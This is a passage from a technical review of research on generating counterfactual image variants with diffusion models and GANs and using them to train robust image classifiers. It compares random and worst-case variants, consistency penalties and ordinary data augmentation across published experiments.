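1. Abduction: recover the noise that reproduces the photograph, given its actual features.
2. Action: set the chosen feature to its new value, and update the features that depend on it.
3. Prediction: generate a picture from the same noise and the new features.

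The noise mostly records low-level structure, so an edit could make a face less recognizable. Rasal and colleagues therefore add a second code for the person's general appearance and keep it fixed during the edit.

A diagram can prevent unwanted changes only if it includes the relevant features. In early experiments, changing the smile sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses. The researchers then added four attributes and held them constant: male, bald, wearing lipstick and wearing a hat. This required labels for all four, and it does not protect against correlations nobody has thought of.

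Making the requested change also trades off against preserving everything else. Conditions tend to have too little effect on a diffusion model's output, so programs amplify that effect through guidance. The network predicts the noise once without the condition and once with it. The program then multiplies the difference by a factor ω and adds the result to the prediction made without the condition. If the predictions for a pixel are 0.2 without the condition and 0.3 with it, a factor of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5.

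For edits that added or removed glasses, guidance with ω = 3 raised a classifier's score for the intended result from 94.1 to 99.3 out of 100. But guidance also raised the error in reproducing a photograph with no edit requested, from 0.034 to 0.196. With the appearance code and the same guidance, the score was 97.7, and the edited faces stayed closer to the originals, with a measure of perceived difference falling from 0.197 to 0.107.

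The most practical test used mammograms, where triangular and circular skin markers are spuriously associated with cancer. Rasal and colleagues tried to remove the markers while holding breast density and the cancer label fixed, and succeeded for 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles. An edited image is a semantic variant for a cancer detector only if the signs of disease are intact, and these rates don't measure that.

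This kind of control requires labels for every feature in the diagram, and Rasal and colleagues list slow generation as a limitation. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that one earlier approach trained a separate diffusion model for each feature. *Causal-Adapter* instead adds a module to a text-to-image model to learn how the features affect each other.

### Training classifiers on the edits

Rasal and colleagues propose data augmentation as a future use but train no classifier on their edits. Bender and Morik (2026) train classifiers on their own edits in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. One of their classifiers had to recognize blond hair after training on photographs in which gender matched the hair label 98% of the time.

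The method first converts each photograph into a code with CLIP, an existing network for images and text, and uses inversion to recover the noise. It then divides the code into directions that should correspond to separate features. These directions can come from labelled attributes. Without labels, a statistical decomposition finds the directions along which the codes vary most, and a person inspects sample edits to interpret each one. To edit the photograph, the program changes the code along one direction until a simple approximation of the classifier gives the opposite score. A diffusion model then generates a picture from the new code and the recovered noise.

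A "teacher", which may be a person or an automatic procedure, decides whether to keep the edited picture. Suppose the edit makes a blond woman look like a man, and the classifier changes its answer to "not blond". The teacher adds the picture to the training data with its original label if the hair is still blond, and discards it if the hair has changed colour. Bender and Morik then retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset, which is ordinary data augmentation without a consistency penalty.

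On a test set that balanced hair colour and gender, average accuracy across the four groups rose from 74.3% to 78.3%. DFR, an alternative that doesn't use generated images, reached 77.5%, and a difference of 0.8 points is too small to show an advantage with 1,000 test images. On artificial pictures of squares, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 91.9%, compared with 78.6% for the best alternative. However, the encoder for the squares was trained on the true position and brightness values, which made the features unusually easy to separate.

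The method generated about 12 faces per second on one high-end graphics processor. The most effective competitor, which optimizes each picture separately, took about 50 seconds per face. But the slower method's edits were more reliable: 92% of them changed the predictions of both the classifier and a second classifier, compared with 42% for the faster method. Bender and Morik think that inversion smooths away details and that some altered codes fall outside the range the decoder can handle.

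*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a consistency penalty, and the causal diagram determines where it applies. In one set of digits that Rasal and colleagues used, thickness influences brightness, so thicker strokes are also brighter. Editing only the brightness should therefore leave the predicted thickness unchanged, and the penalty grows if it doesn't. Editing the thickness should change the brightness, so the program compares the predicted brightness with the value that the causal model gives for the new thickness. When a label is missing, the model fills it in with its own prediction. The penalty helps train the image generator and its causal model, so its use here doesn't show whether a separate classifier would benefit.

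Some researchers want edits that change the label. *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another category, and uses the results to train prompts. Because the category changes, a model should give different answers for the original and edited images.

### Checking that the label still applies

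Rasal and colleagues measure the quality of edits in three ways. Composition compares a photograph with the model's output when no change is requested. Reversibility compares the photograph with the result of making an edit and then undoing it. Effectiveness measures whether a classifier or another program detects the intended change.

A method can score well on one of these measures by failing another. In their comparison on handwritten digits, an earlier diffusion method called DiffSCM had the smallest reversibility error, but only because it hardly changed the pictures. A classifier recognized the intended digit in 17% of its edits. An edit that removed a person's glasses along with the smile, and restored both afterwards, would also score well on reversibility. An effectiveness test would detect the missing glasses only if it also checked for glasses.

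Bender and Morik train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, so that invisible noise which fools one is unlikely to fool the other. But the first relies on gender to recognize blond hair, and a good imitation does too. Their method therefore depends on the teacher to judge whether an edit preserved the hair colour, because agreement between the two classifiers doesn't show this.

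Bender and Morik group the edits by direction so that a person doesn't have to judge each one. With 10 directions, three classifiers and 100 edits per direction for each classifier, grouping reduces the number of judgements from 3,000 to 10. But each judgement then covers a whole group, including any edits in it that went wrong.

Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, checked pictures by hand. To study how explanations of a classifier's decisions change, they generated series of faces in which glasses gradually appeared. They removed unrealistic faces from the training data and discarded series whose final picture was unreliable. These checks were essential because they used the generator's setting to measure how far the glasses had appeared. Checking by hand would be impractical for a method that generates new variants at every training step, but AI judges,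 like those Ruck and colleagues used for weather edits, could handle larger numbers.

Undetected errors do more harm in worst-case training, which searches for variants with high loss. If an edit removes the smile but keeps the label "smiling", a good smile detector will have a high loss on it, so the search will tend to select it. Gowal and colleagues search only small changes around randomly drawn fine codes. This helps keep the faces realistic, but the label can still be wrong if the fine codes affect the answer or if the reconstruction has already lost the smile.

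## Should training use random variants or the hardest ones?

A face generator can produce thousands of recoloured variants of a single photograph, far more than a network can train on. A training program can draw a few at random, or it can search for variants that the network gets wrong. Random drawing takes little computation, but the network will already handle many of the variants. Searching takes more, and it can select variants that are hard only because their labels are wrong. In experiments so far, searching has helped most when the generator rarely produced difficult variants. In other cases, random variants have often worked about as well.

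### How AdvMix finds a hard variant

Gowal and colleagues call their method AdvMix. It keeps the coarse part of a photograph's code and searches for a fine part that gives the classifier a high loss. For faces, their published program works like this:

1. Draw random numbers and let StyleGAN turn them into a fine code.
2. Combine this with the photograph's coarse code, generate a picture, and compute the loss for the photograph's label.
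3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the fine code, and move every number in that code by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than 0.03 from its starting value, set it back to that limit. This step is called projection.
5. After seven rounds of steps 2 to 4, start again with new random numbers, five times in all.

The classifier then trains on the picture with the highest loss, using the original's label. AdvMix has no loss term that compares two predictions, so the predictions come to agree only because each variant has to receive the correct label.

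The search generates about 40 pictures for every training example. Random mixing, which Gowal and colleagues use for comparison, stops after step 1 and trains on a single picture. Both methods use the same generator and the same labels, so comparing them shows what the search adds.

### When hard variants are rare

The first comparison used coloured digits. Each digit had its own typical colour in the training images, but colours were random in the test images. With a balanced generator and a small convolutional network, random mixing reached 99.11% accuracy and AdvMix 99.19%. Gowal and colleagues then trained the generator mostly on zeros, so that most variants took on the zeros' colour. Random mixing fell to 97.63% and AdvMix to 98.79%.

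The effect was larger in the test with red, green and blue digits, which used a linear classifier (a model that can only compute weighted sums of pixel values).

| Digits used to train the generator | Random mixing | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

In the last row, only about one random variant in 1,000 should be green or blue, so mistakes on those colours hardly affect the average loss. The search looks for variants with a high loss, however rarely the generator produces them by chance. Five random starts would include a green or blue digit only 0.5% of the time, so the search probably found most of these digits through its gradient steps. Neither method would help if the generator couldn't produce green.

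With balanced colours, random mixing was better by 3.5 points. Gowal and colleagues suggest that worst-case training can be unstable because each update to the classifier can change which variant is hardest, and so which images it trains on next. They did not test this explanation.

The faces came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On the original test photographs, the smile detector was 90.22% accurate with ordinary training, 90.36% with random mixing and 92.29% with AdvMix, which made 21% fewer errors than ordinary training. AdvMix also improved on ordinary training for the three unnamed attributes, by between 1.1 and 2.1 points. Random mixing improved two of them but lowered the third from 78.05% to 76.41%. Gowal and colleagues take these results as a sign that the test photographs differ slightly in colouring from the training photographs, and that random mixing finds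 the colourings that matter only by luck.

These are modest gains on a small problem. The network had five layers, the faces measured 64 by 64 pixels, and the paper reports one accuracy per method with no spread across runs. A much simpler method, pasting a patch of one photograph into another, matched AdvMix on one of the unnamed attributes.

The difference was far larger when Gowal and colleagues counted a face as correct only if a longer search found no misclassified variant. Ordinary training scored 18.60% on smiles, random mixing 23.51% and AdvMix 74.55%. So for roughly 70% of faces, the ordinary detector was right about the photograph but wrong about some recolouring of it, and training on random variants helped only a little. But this test favours AdvMix, because it uses the same generator and the same kind of search as AdvMix's training. Some of the variants may also have lost the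 smile.

### Three ways to use one generator

Robey and colleagues compared random and hard variants across many more kinds of change. Their generator G(x, δ) adds snow, haze or brightness to a picture x, and a few numbers δ control the result. They used it in three training algorithms:

- **Random variants:** draw k values of δ, generate k variants and train on all of them.
- **Worst sample:** draw k values of δ and train only on the draw with the highest loss.
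- **Gradient search:** start from δ = 0 and take k gradient steps that raise the loss, keeping each number in δ between −1 and 1.

All three also include the loss on the original picture, with a weight of up to 1. In the experiments below, the generator learned each change from unlabelled pictures, and the classifier had labels only for pictures without the change. The table gives percentage accuracy on pictures with the change. SVHN contains house numbers, and GTSRB and CURE-TSR contain road signs.

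| Change | Ordinary training | Random variants | Worst sample | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brighter | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, more contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, brighter | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, more contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
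| Average | 49.0 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 64.2 |

Most of the benefit came from using generated variants, and choosing the worst sample added less than a point on average. Results from gradient search varied widely. Compared with random variants, it was 16.5 points better on brighter GTSRB signs but 18.9 points worse on house numbers with more contrast. It did best in two of nine further tests, where the generator had learned the change from a different dataset.

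The small difference between training on random variants and training on the worst sampled ones may be due to how the algorithm chooses. The published pseudocode sums the loss over a whole batch of images and keeps or discards the batch's variants together. Hard and easy variants within a batch largely cancel out, so the batch it keeps is only slightly harder than a random one. Choosing the worst variant separately for each image would be a stronger test.

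Robey and colleagues also varied k on brighter house numbers. With k = 1, training on random variants and training on the worst sample are the same procedure, yet they scored 81.7% and 81.2%, so a difference of half a point means little. With k = 20, the worst sample reached 83.2% and random variants 80.3%. Gradient search scored 81.9% with one step and between 75.6% and 79.9% with more. Robey and colleagues think extra steps find more extreme forms of the change, and training on such pictures may prepare a model poorly for ordinary bright ones. These accuracies are hard to reconcile with the table, where gradient search scored 52.2% on what appears to be the same change.

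Robey and colleagues got their most prominent results with random variants, without searching for hard cases. They trained ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer design and the largest networks in the study, on 50 ImageNet categories. They tested them on ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet's test photographs with artificial damage such as fog or frost. Training with three random variants per photograph raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightness, from 16.3% to 36.0% on frost, from 20.9% to 31.1% on snow, from 41.1% to 50.0% on contrast and from 8.7% to 24.6% on fog.

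The comparison with AugMix, which combines hand-written alterations, is less informative because something probably went wrong with that baseline. AugMix did better on fog, at 29.1%, but scored about 1% or less on snow, contrast and brightness, where random guessing among 50 categories would give 2%.

Training on variants also helped with changes more severe than any the generator had learned. The generator learned from snow at level 2, on a scale where 5 is a blizzard, and the classifier trained on the worst of ten generated variants. At level 5, the classifier reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training that included labelled pictures at level 2. For haze, the figures were 70.1% and 47.5%. Robey and colleagues didn't run this test with random variants, so it doesn't show whether choosing the worst variant mattered.

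The experiment with saved versions of a contrast generator also used the worst of ten samples. The poorest version still gave almost no benefit, so picking the hardest of several samples can't make up for a bad generator.

### Why small pixel changes need a gradient

Both groups took the idea of worst-case training from research on changes too small for a person to notice. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the standard objective:

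min over θ of Σ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the usual loss, and ε limits how far the altered picture x′ may be from the original x. On CIFAR-10, each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The program takes ten gradient steps of 2 units each and projects the picture back within this limit after every step.

Robey and colleagues point out that gradient search works better than random sampling for pixel changes, but they don't explain why their own results mostly favoured random sampling. The number of dimensions is a likely reason. Ten random draws have a 65% chance of including one from the hardest tenth of all variants. When δ has only two or eight numbers, such a variant may be nearly as hard as the hardest one. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the effects of random changes to them mostly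 cancel out. The combinations that fool a network are so rare that finding them requires the gradient. AdvMix's fine code for a face has 5,120 numbers, which may be why its search found so many failures that random mixing missed.

Training on pixel changes often makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on three attributes, while AdvMix raised accuracy on all four. This may be because recoloured faces resemble the photographs the network will be used on, whereas carefully chosen pixel noise does not.

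Another problem is robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered test pictures falls while the training loss keeps improving. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's dissertation, shows this on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on pictures altered by a ten-step search peaked at 46.7% and fell to 39.9% by the end of training, although accuracy on unaltered pictures barely changed.

The dissertation attributes the problem to searching for the variant with the highest loss, which is not always one that the network gets wrong. Suppose there are three labels. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 on one variant and the others 0.3 each, its answer is right and the loss is 0.92. If it gives the correct label 0.45 on another variant and a wrong label 0.5, its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. The search would pick the first variant, which the network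 already classifies correctly. The dissertation instead runs one search for each wrong label and keeps the variant on which a wrong label beats the correct one by the most. With this method, accuracy fell only slightly, from a peak of 45.7% to 45.4% at the end, but the method needs nine searches per picture on CIFAR-10 instead of one. AdvMix and the algorithms of Robey and colleagues also search for a high loss, so they could have the same weakness.

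The most effective remedy so far, according to Huang and colleagues, is to enlarge the training set with images from a diffusion model. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use 1 million to 50 million such images. This method combines the two approaches, since the diffusion model generates images without regard to difficulty and a gradient search then finds the worst pixel change for each one. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by how well they withstand pixel changes, use generated data. It adds that generated images still differ noticeably from real ones, which limits their value for training.

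Protection against pixel changes doesn't seem to extend to changes in the scene. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) had a language model add an object, an attribute or a setting to captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A diffusion model turned each new caption into a picture. They kept the picture that gave a ResNet-50 the highest loss and edited its caption again, for up to three rounds. Neither networks trained to withstand pixel changes nor networks built to withstand larger shifts, such as blur or changes of style, did better on the resulting pictures than an ordinary network. The paper uses the pictures only for testing, so whether training on them would help remains unknown.

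### Steering a diffusion model towards hard images

The strongest recent evidence for choosing hard examples comes from a much larger experiment than those of 2019 and 2020. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers entirely on images that a diffusion model generated from category names. Training began with randomly generated images. Whenever accuracy on real photographs stopped rising, the program generated more images that were meant to be hard for the classifier.

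They measure difficulty by entropy, −Σ p · ln(p) over all labels, which is highest when the classifier gives every label the same probability. At each denoising step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the entropy of the classifier's prediction for it, and shifts the image to raise that entropy. This avoids generating many images and discarding most of them.

For 100 ImageNet categories, 400,000 images produced this way gave the same accuracy as 3 million random ones. For all 1,000 categories, 640,000 gave better accuracy than 13 million random ones. In longer training runs, the method reached 55.1% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, far below the 82.6% reached by a classifier trained on real photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the method scored higher, with 57.2% against 44.6% for the classifier trained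 on real photographs.

Generating an image with steering took 1.82 times as long as generating one without it. Producing many images and keeping only the hardest gave similar benefits but took about five times as much compute in total.

Difficulty also changed during training. Images that the classifier got wrong when the program added them had often been easier for it earlier. A set of hard images chosen before training can therefore go out of date. However, Sivakumar and colleagues found that six differently trained classifiers often agreed on which edit was hardest. The most common was adding a hot-air balloon, which also lowered the accuracy of three other models by 11.9 points. Some hard variants may therefore be worth generating once and reusing.

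Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generate new images rather than variants of a given photograph, so their results support training on difficult images in general but don't settle which variants of a photograph to use. The small experiments by Gowal and colleagues and by Robey and colleagues are more direct evidence on that question.

### When the hardest variant has the wrong label

Training on the highest-loss variants can turn a small share of wrongly labelled variants into a large share of the training pictures, because wrongly labelled variants tend to have high loss. Suppose one variant in ten has lost the feature that determines its label, and the classifier gives these variants the highest loss. Random drawing then selects a wrongly labelled picture 10% of the time. Choosing the highest-loss variant from five random samples selects one 41% of the time, and choosing from ten selects one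 65% of the time. Wrongly labelled variants become more likely to be selected as the classifier improves, because fewer valid variants still have a high loss.

When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues selected more strictly for hard images, accuracy rose at first and then fell. They attribute the drop to harmful outliers among the hardest images.

A program can check the images before the search chooses among them. Sivakumar and colleagues discard any picture in which an object detector can't find the labelled object. To test the detector, they asked seven people to look at 699 pictures generated without this check. The detector's results matched their judgements on 521. It would have rejected 99 pictures that did contain the object and accepted 79 that didn't, and a search for high loss would tend to select pictures like those 79.

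The average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers fell to 77.0% after one round of edits and 24.0% after three. Generated pictures with unedited captions lowered accuracy by no more than about one point, so the artificial look of the images doesn't explain the fall. Missing or added objects may explain part of it. ImageNet has a category for balloons, so a classifier that answers "balloon" for a dragonfly beside a hot-air balloon has named something in the picture. Checking that the labelled object is present doesn't rule out such cases.

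*SafeFix* (2025) generates images to repair a classifier's known failures and uses a vision-language model to filter out images with wrong labels. In one test, a network trained on 8,000 of these images reached 91.2% accuracy on another 2,000. The same test with images from an earlier method, HiBug, gave 81.7%. This suggests that SafeFix's images match their labels more consistently, but the test didn't measure accuracy on real photographs.

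Choosing images by entropy instead of loss gives some protection, without a filter, against edits that make the label wrong. If an edit has removed a smile and the detector gives "smiling" a probability of 0.05, the loss for the old label is 3.0, near the top of any ranking by loss. The entropy is only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an undecided prediction, so a search for high entropy would skip the image. But it would also skip a smiling face that the detector confidently misclassifies because of make-up, which is the kind of failure AdvMix was designed to find.

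## Does a consistency penalty beat ordinary data augmentation?

In controlled tests, models trained with a consistency penalty have usually been one or two percentage points more accurate than models trained with ordinary data augmentation. The advantage was largest when labels or variants were scarce, but the penalty did worse when the variants often changed the correct answer. However, the two most careful studies, by Yang and colleagues and Botev and colleagues, used only hand-written transformations such as crops, flips and colour changes. A few recent experiments with generated variants mostly favour methods that compare versions of an image, but none compares exactly these two methods.

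### What a constraint saves in linear regression

Yang and colleagues start with linear regression, where they can calculate the error exactly. A linear model multiplies each of d input features by a coefficient and adds the results. There are N training examples, and each answer is the output of an unknown true model plus random noise with variance σ². Every example also has variants with the same correct answer.

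The excess risk is the average squared difference between the fitted model's outputs and the true model's outputs, over all the examples and variants. The theorem gives its expected value for both methods:

| Method | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint: an example and its variants must get equal outputs | (d − d_aug)σ²/N |
| Augmentation: each variant is an extra example with the original's answer | (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N |

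Here d_aug is the number of independent directions in which the variants differ from the originals. If the alterations change 25 of 30 features independently, d_aug is 25. The number d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and measures how much noise ordinary data augmentation still picks up in those directions.

Suppose there are 30 features and 50 examples, σ is 1, d_aug is 25 and d′ is 10. The excess risk is (30 − 25)/50 = 0.10 with the constraint and (30 − 25 + 10)/50 = 0.30 with augmentation.

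The constraint helps because each coefficient estimated from noisy answers adds σ²/N to the excess risk. An example x and its variant x′ get equal outputs only if the model's output for the difference x′ − x is zero. If the differences span 25 directions, the model's output can't depend on any of them, which leaves only five coefficients to estimate. The constraint doesn't rule out the true model, because its output doesn't depend on those directions either.

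Augmentation discourages such responses but doesn't always eliminate them. For example, noise in the original examples might give a coefficient of 1 to a single feature that has no bearing on the answer. If the variants double the feature and keep the answer, the best fit to the enlarged data has a coefficient of 0.6. If the variants reverse the feature's sign instead, the coefficient falls to 0 because each variant cancels out its original. The constraint gives 0 in both cases, so its advantage depends on the kind of alteration. Here, d′ is 0.9 for doubling and 0 for reversing the sign. Yang and colleagues simulated a 30-feature problem with these two alterations, and the results matched their formulas.

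The theorem doesn't cover the networks that people use for photographs. For a small two-layer network, Yang and colleagues derive upper limits on the error instead. With one variant per example and alterations in all directions but one, the limit is proportional to √(1/N) for the constraint and √(d/N) for augmentation. Upper limits are weaker evidence, because the actual errors could be well below both.

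### When variants change the correct answer

Now suppose the feature does matter. The correct answer equals the feature, with no noise, so the true coefficient is 1. A variant doubles the feature but keeps the old answer, which is now wrong. Augmentation again gives a coefficient of 0.6. This error is a bias, meaning that collecting more examples doesn't remove it, because their variants all contain the same mistake.

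The effect of a consistency penalty depends on its weight. Yang and colleagues' formula gives a coefficient of 0.67 at a weight of 1 and 0.95 at a weight of 0.1. An infinite weight, which amounts to the hard constraint, gives 0, which is worse than augmentation. They prove more generally that, in linear regression, the excess risk with the best weight approaches zero as the number of examples grows, while augmentation keeps a bias. The penalty can avoid this bias because its labelled loss uses only the originals, whose answers are correct apart from noise, whereas augmentation also trains directly on the variants' wrong answers.

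In one simulation, 10 of 30 features mattered, and the variants added noise to 24 features, including four of those 10. The penalty beat augmentation when its weight was suitable, and the best weight was 3.2.

Part of this advantage comes from having a weight to tune. Yang and colleagues give augmentation no such weight, but they could add one by scaling down the loss on the variants. In the doubling example, giving each variant a tenth of the weight of an original would raise the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.86. A completely fair comparison would tune the weight in both methods.

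### Tests with 10,000 labelled photographs

Yang and colleagues then compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They used 10,000 labelled photographs and, in most tests, seven variants of each. The variants came from RandAugment, a program that applies randomly chosen hand-written transformations. Both methods used the same network and training settings, and each result is an average over five runs.

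Ordinary data augmentation reached 69.40% accuracy. The consistency penalty beat it with a weight of 5 (70.56%) or 10 (70.52%), but did worse with a weight of 1 (68.63%) or 20 (68.65%). With a weight of 0, which amounts to training without the variants, accuracy was 62.82%. So most of the improvement came from using the variants, and the penalty at its best weights added about one point over augmentation.

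*Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (Dong, 2023), a dissertation by a co-author of the study, adds tests with different numbers of labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a penalty weight of 10 throughout.

| Test | Augmentation | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 variant per photograph | 67.92 | 70.06 | +2.14 |
| 3 variants | 69.04 | 70.77 | +1.73 |
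| 7 variants | 69.25 | 70.74 | +1.49 |
| 15 variants | 69.30 | 70.31 | +1.01 |
| 1 transformation per variant | 68.56 | 70.66 | +2.10 |
| 2 transformations | 69.32 | 70.65 | +1.33 |
| 5 transformations | 69.97 | 70.01 | +0.04 |
| 10 transformations | 69.66 | 68.95 | −0.71 |
| 1,000 labels | 31.11 | 33.59 | +2.48 |
| 10,000 labels | 68.89 | 70.71 | +1.82 |
| 20,000 labels | 76.79 | 76.86 | +0.07 |

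The penalty makes better use of a few variants than augmentation does. Training with the penalty and one variant per photograph gave higher accuracy than augmentation with 15 variants. The advantage almost disappeared with 20,000 labels, and Dong suggests that variants matter less when there are enough real examples.

The reversal after ten transformations is the most important warning for anyone using generated variants. A picture randomly changed ten times in a row may no longer match its label. Yang and colleagues believe that the penalty then forces the model to give the same prediction for pictures whose correct labels differ.

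That explanation may be incomplete, because a penalty doesn't always do worse than augmentation when variants are badly damaged. When Dong tested variants with 100 transformations, augmentation lowered accuracy from 62.82% without variants to 61.35%, while the penalty raised it to 64.30% with a weight of 1 and 64.00% with a weight of 10. So the same weight that did worse than augmentation after ten transformations did better after 100. Perhaps the old labels are still right often enough after ten transformations for the network to learn from them, but not after 100.

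Yang and colleagues also added the penalty to FixMatch, a method for learning from unlabelled photographs. With 10,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled photographs, this raised accuracy from 67.74% to 71.24%. They didn't test FixMatch with the extra variants as ordinary labelled data, so the result doesn't show that the penalty was better than augmentation.

### Why averaging over variants isn't enough

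Botev and colleagues use a consistency penalty together with data augmentation. They tested averaging the losses, the probabilities or the logits over several random crops and flips of each photograph. Averaging the probabilities or the logits doesn't make the predictions for the individual crops agree.

For example, suppose a smile detector always gives "not smiling" a logit of 0, and gives "smiling" a logit of 3 on each of two crops of a smiling face. The average logit for "smiling" is 3, and the loss computed from it is 0.05. Logits of 7 and −1 have the same average and therefore the same loss, although the detector gives "smiling" a probability of only 27% on the second crop. Computing the loss on each crop and then averaging gives 0.05 for the matching pair and 0.66 for the other.

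Botev and colleagues show the same thing with a two-parameter model. Averaging the losses gives a single best solution, which is invariant, while averaging the logits gives a line of equally good solutions, only one of which is invariant.

The table shows percentage accuracy on single test pictures. The CIFAR-100 network trained on 16 variants of each photograph, and the ImageNet networks trained on eight. With one variant and no penalty, the three networks reached 74.1%, 78.2% and 80.3%.

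| Network | KL penalty | Average the losses | Average the probabilities | Average the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | no | 75.0 | 72.5 | 64.3 |
| | yes | 75.9 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| NF-ResNet-101, ImageNet | no | 79.3 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| | yes | 80.1 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| NFNet-F0, ImageNet | no | 81.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| | yes | 81.9 | 82.2 | 81.9 |

The penalty removes almost all of the difference between the three losses, which is good evidence that similar predictions for individual variants matter. Averaging the losses is closest to ordinary augmentation, and adding the penalty to it gains 0.6 to 0.9 points. Training on several variants instead of one adds about a point without any penalty. The ImageNet results come from one run each, but the gain appeared with both networks. On CIFAR-100, the gain stayed about the same when Botev and colleagues made the network wider or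 deeper.

### What augmentation does besides teaching invariance

Augmentation seems to do more than teach invariance. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) compared an ordinary network trained on random horizontal flips with networks designed to be flip-invariant. They built the invariant networks in three ways, for example by averaging the predictions for a picture and its mirror image. On CINIC-10, a collection of about 200,000 small photographs, the ordinary network did better with small and medium training sets, and the invariant networks caught up only as the number of photographs grew.

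In another experiment, each category consisted of rotated copies of a single photograph, so the test pictures differed from the training pictures in their category only by rotation. Flips and crops can't produce any of these test pictures, but training with either still improved accuracy, and crops helped a great deal. So augmentation can help even when it teaches an invariance that the task doesn't need.

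Geiping and colleagues think that randomness during training explains part of this. Each training update uses a small random batch of pictures, so the updates vary. Without augmentation, this variation fades as the network memorizes its training data, but random variants sustain it. Networks with more variation late in training also ended up at flatter solutions, where small changes to their internal numbers raised the loss less. Earlier research has associated flat solutions with better accuracy on new data.

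This is a correlation, and it doesn't fit all the evidence. Putting several variants of a picture into the same batch reduces the variation, but Botev and colleagues found it improves accuracy. Still, these experiments are a reason to add a penalty to augmentation instead of replacing augmentation with a hard constraint. A penalty computed on random variants also changes from one update to the next, so it may have some of the same benefit.

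### Comparisons with generated variants

The cleanest comparison with generated variants comes from medical scans. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a generative model to show how a mammogram or chest X-ray would have looked if taken on a different scanner. They then trained networks by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. It makes a network's internal representations of two versions of the same image more similar and usually pushes those of different images apart.

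Two networks were trained on the same real and generated scans, and only the pairing of the scans differed. One network treated each generated scan as a separate image. The other had to give the same prediction for each real scan and its generated version.

With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, pairing gave better results in every setting the researchers tested, with the clearest gains on scanners that were rare in the training data. Adding the scans as separate images was less reliable and sometimes didn't improve on leaving them out. With DINOv2, a more recent method, pairing usually did better too, but the two approaches performed about equally on an outside set of mammograms and when the researchers retrained the whole network on labelled chest X-rays.

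Roschewitz and colleagues also tested how easily another classifier could identify the scanner from a network's representations of mammograms. The classifier was right 85% of the time when the network was trained without generated scans, 87% when it was trained on them as separate images, and 68% when they were paired. So the network kept substantially less scanner information only when the generated scans were paired.

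This supports comparing an image with its variants, but it doesn't test a consistency penalty against ordinary augmentation, because the generated scans had no labels during this stage of training. In ordinary augmentation, an original and its variant share a label, which gives the network some push toward treating them alike. SimCLR with unpaired scans provides no such push and would even drive the two apart if they appeared in the same batch. The advantage of pairing could therefore be smaller in a labelled comparison.

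In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. For each training picture, they cut out the bird and had a diffusion model paint four new backgrounds. They then used contrastive training, without labels, to match pictures of the same bird, and finally trained the classifier on labelled pictures. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst.

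The complete method reached 92.5%. Skipping the matching stage and adding the same generated pictures to the labelled training data gave 89.6%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that adding generated pictures isn't enough. However, skipping the matching stage also removed ten passes of training, and they didn't test the same amount of contrastive training without matched backgrounds.

The results are less impressive when compared with methods that use no generated pictures. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss, reached 91.6%. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, reached 92.3%. So on Waterbirds, generated backgrounds without matching seem to have done worse than none, and with matching they did only about as well as a much simpler method. On MetaShift, another test with misleading backgrounds, the method led more clearly, with 81.7% against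 78.3% for the best alternative.

*Generative Hints* (Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu, 2025) used a KL penalty on the classifier's predictions, as Botev and colleagues did. A StyleGAN3 generator produced unlabelled pictures of cars, aircraft, birds or flowers. A hand-written program flipped, cropped or recoloured each picture, and the penalty compared the classifier's predictions before and after the change. The labelled photographs received ordinary augmentation with the same kinds of transformation.

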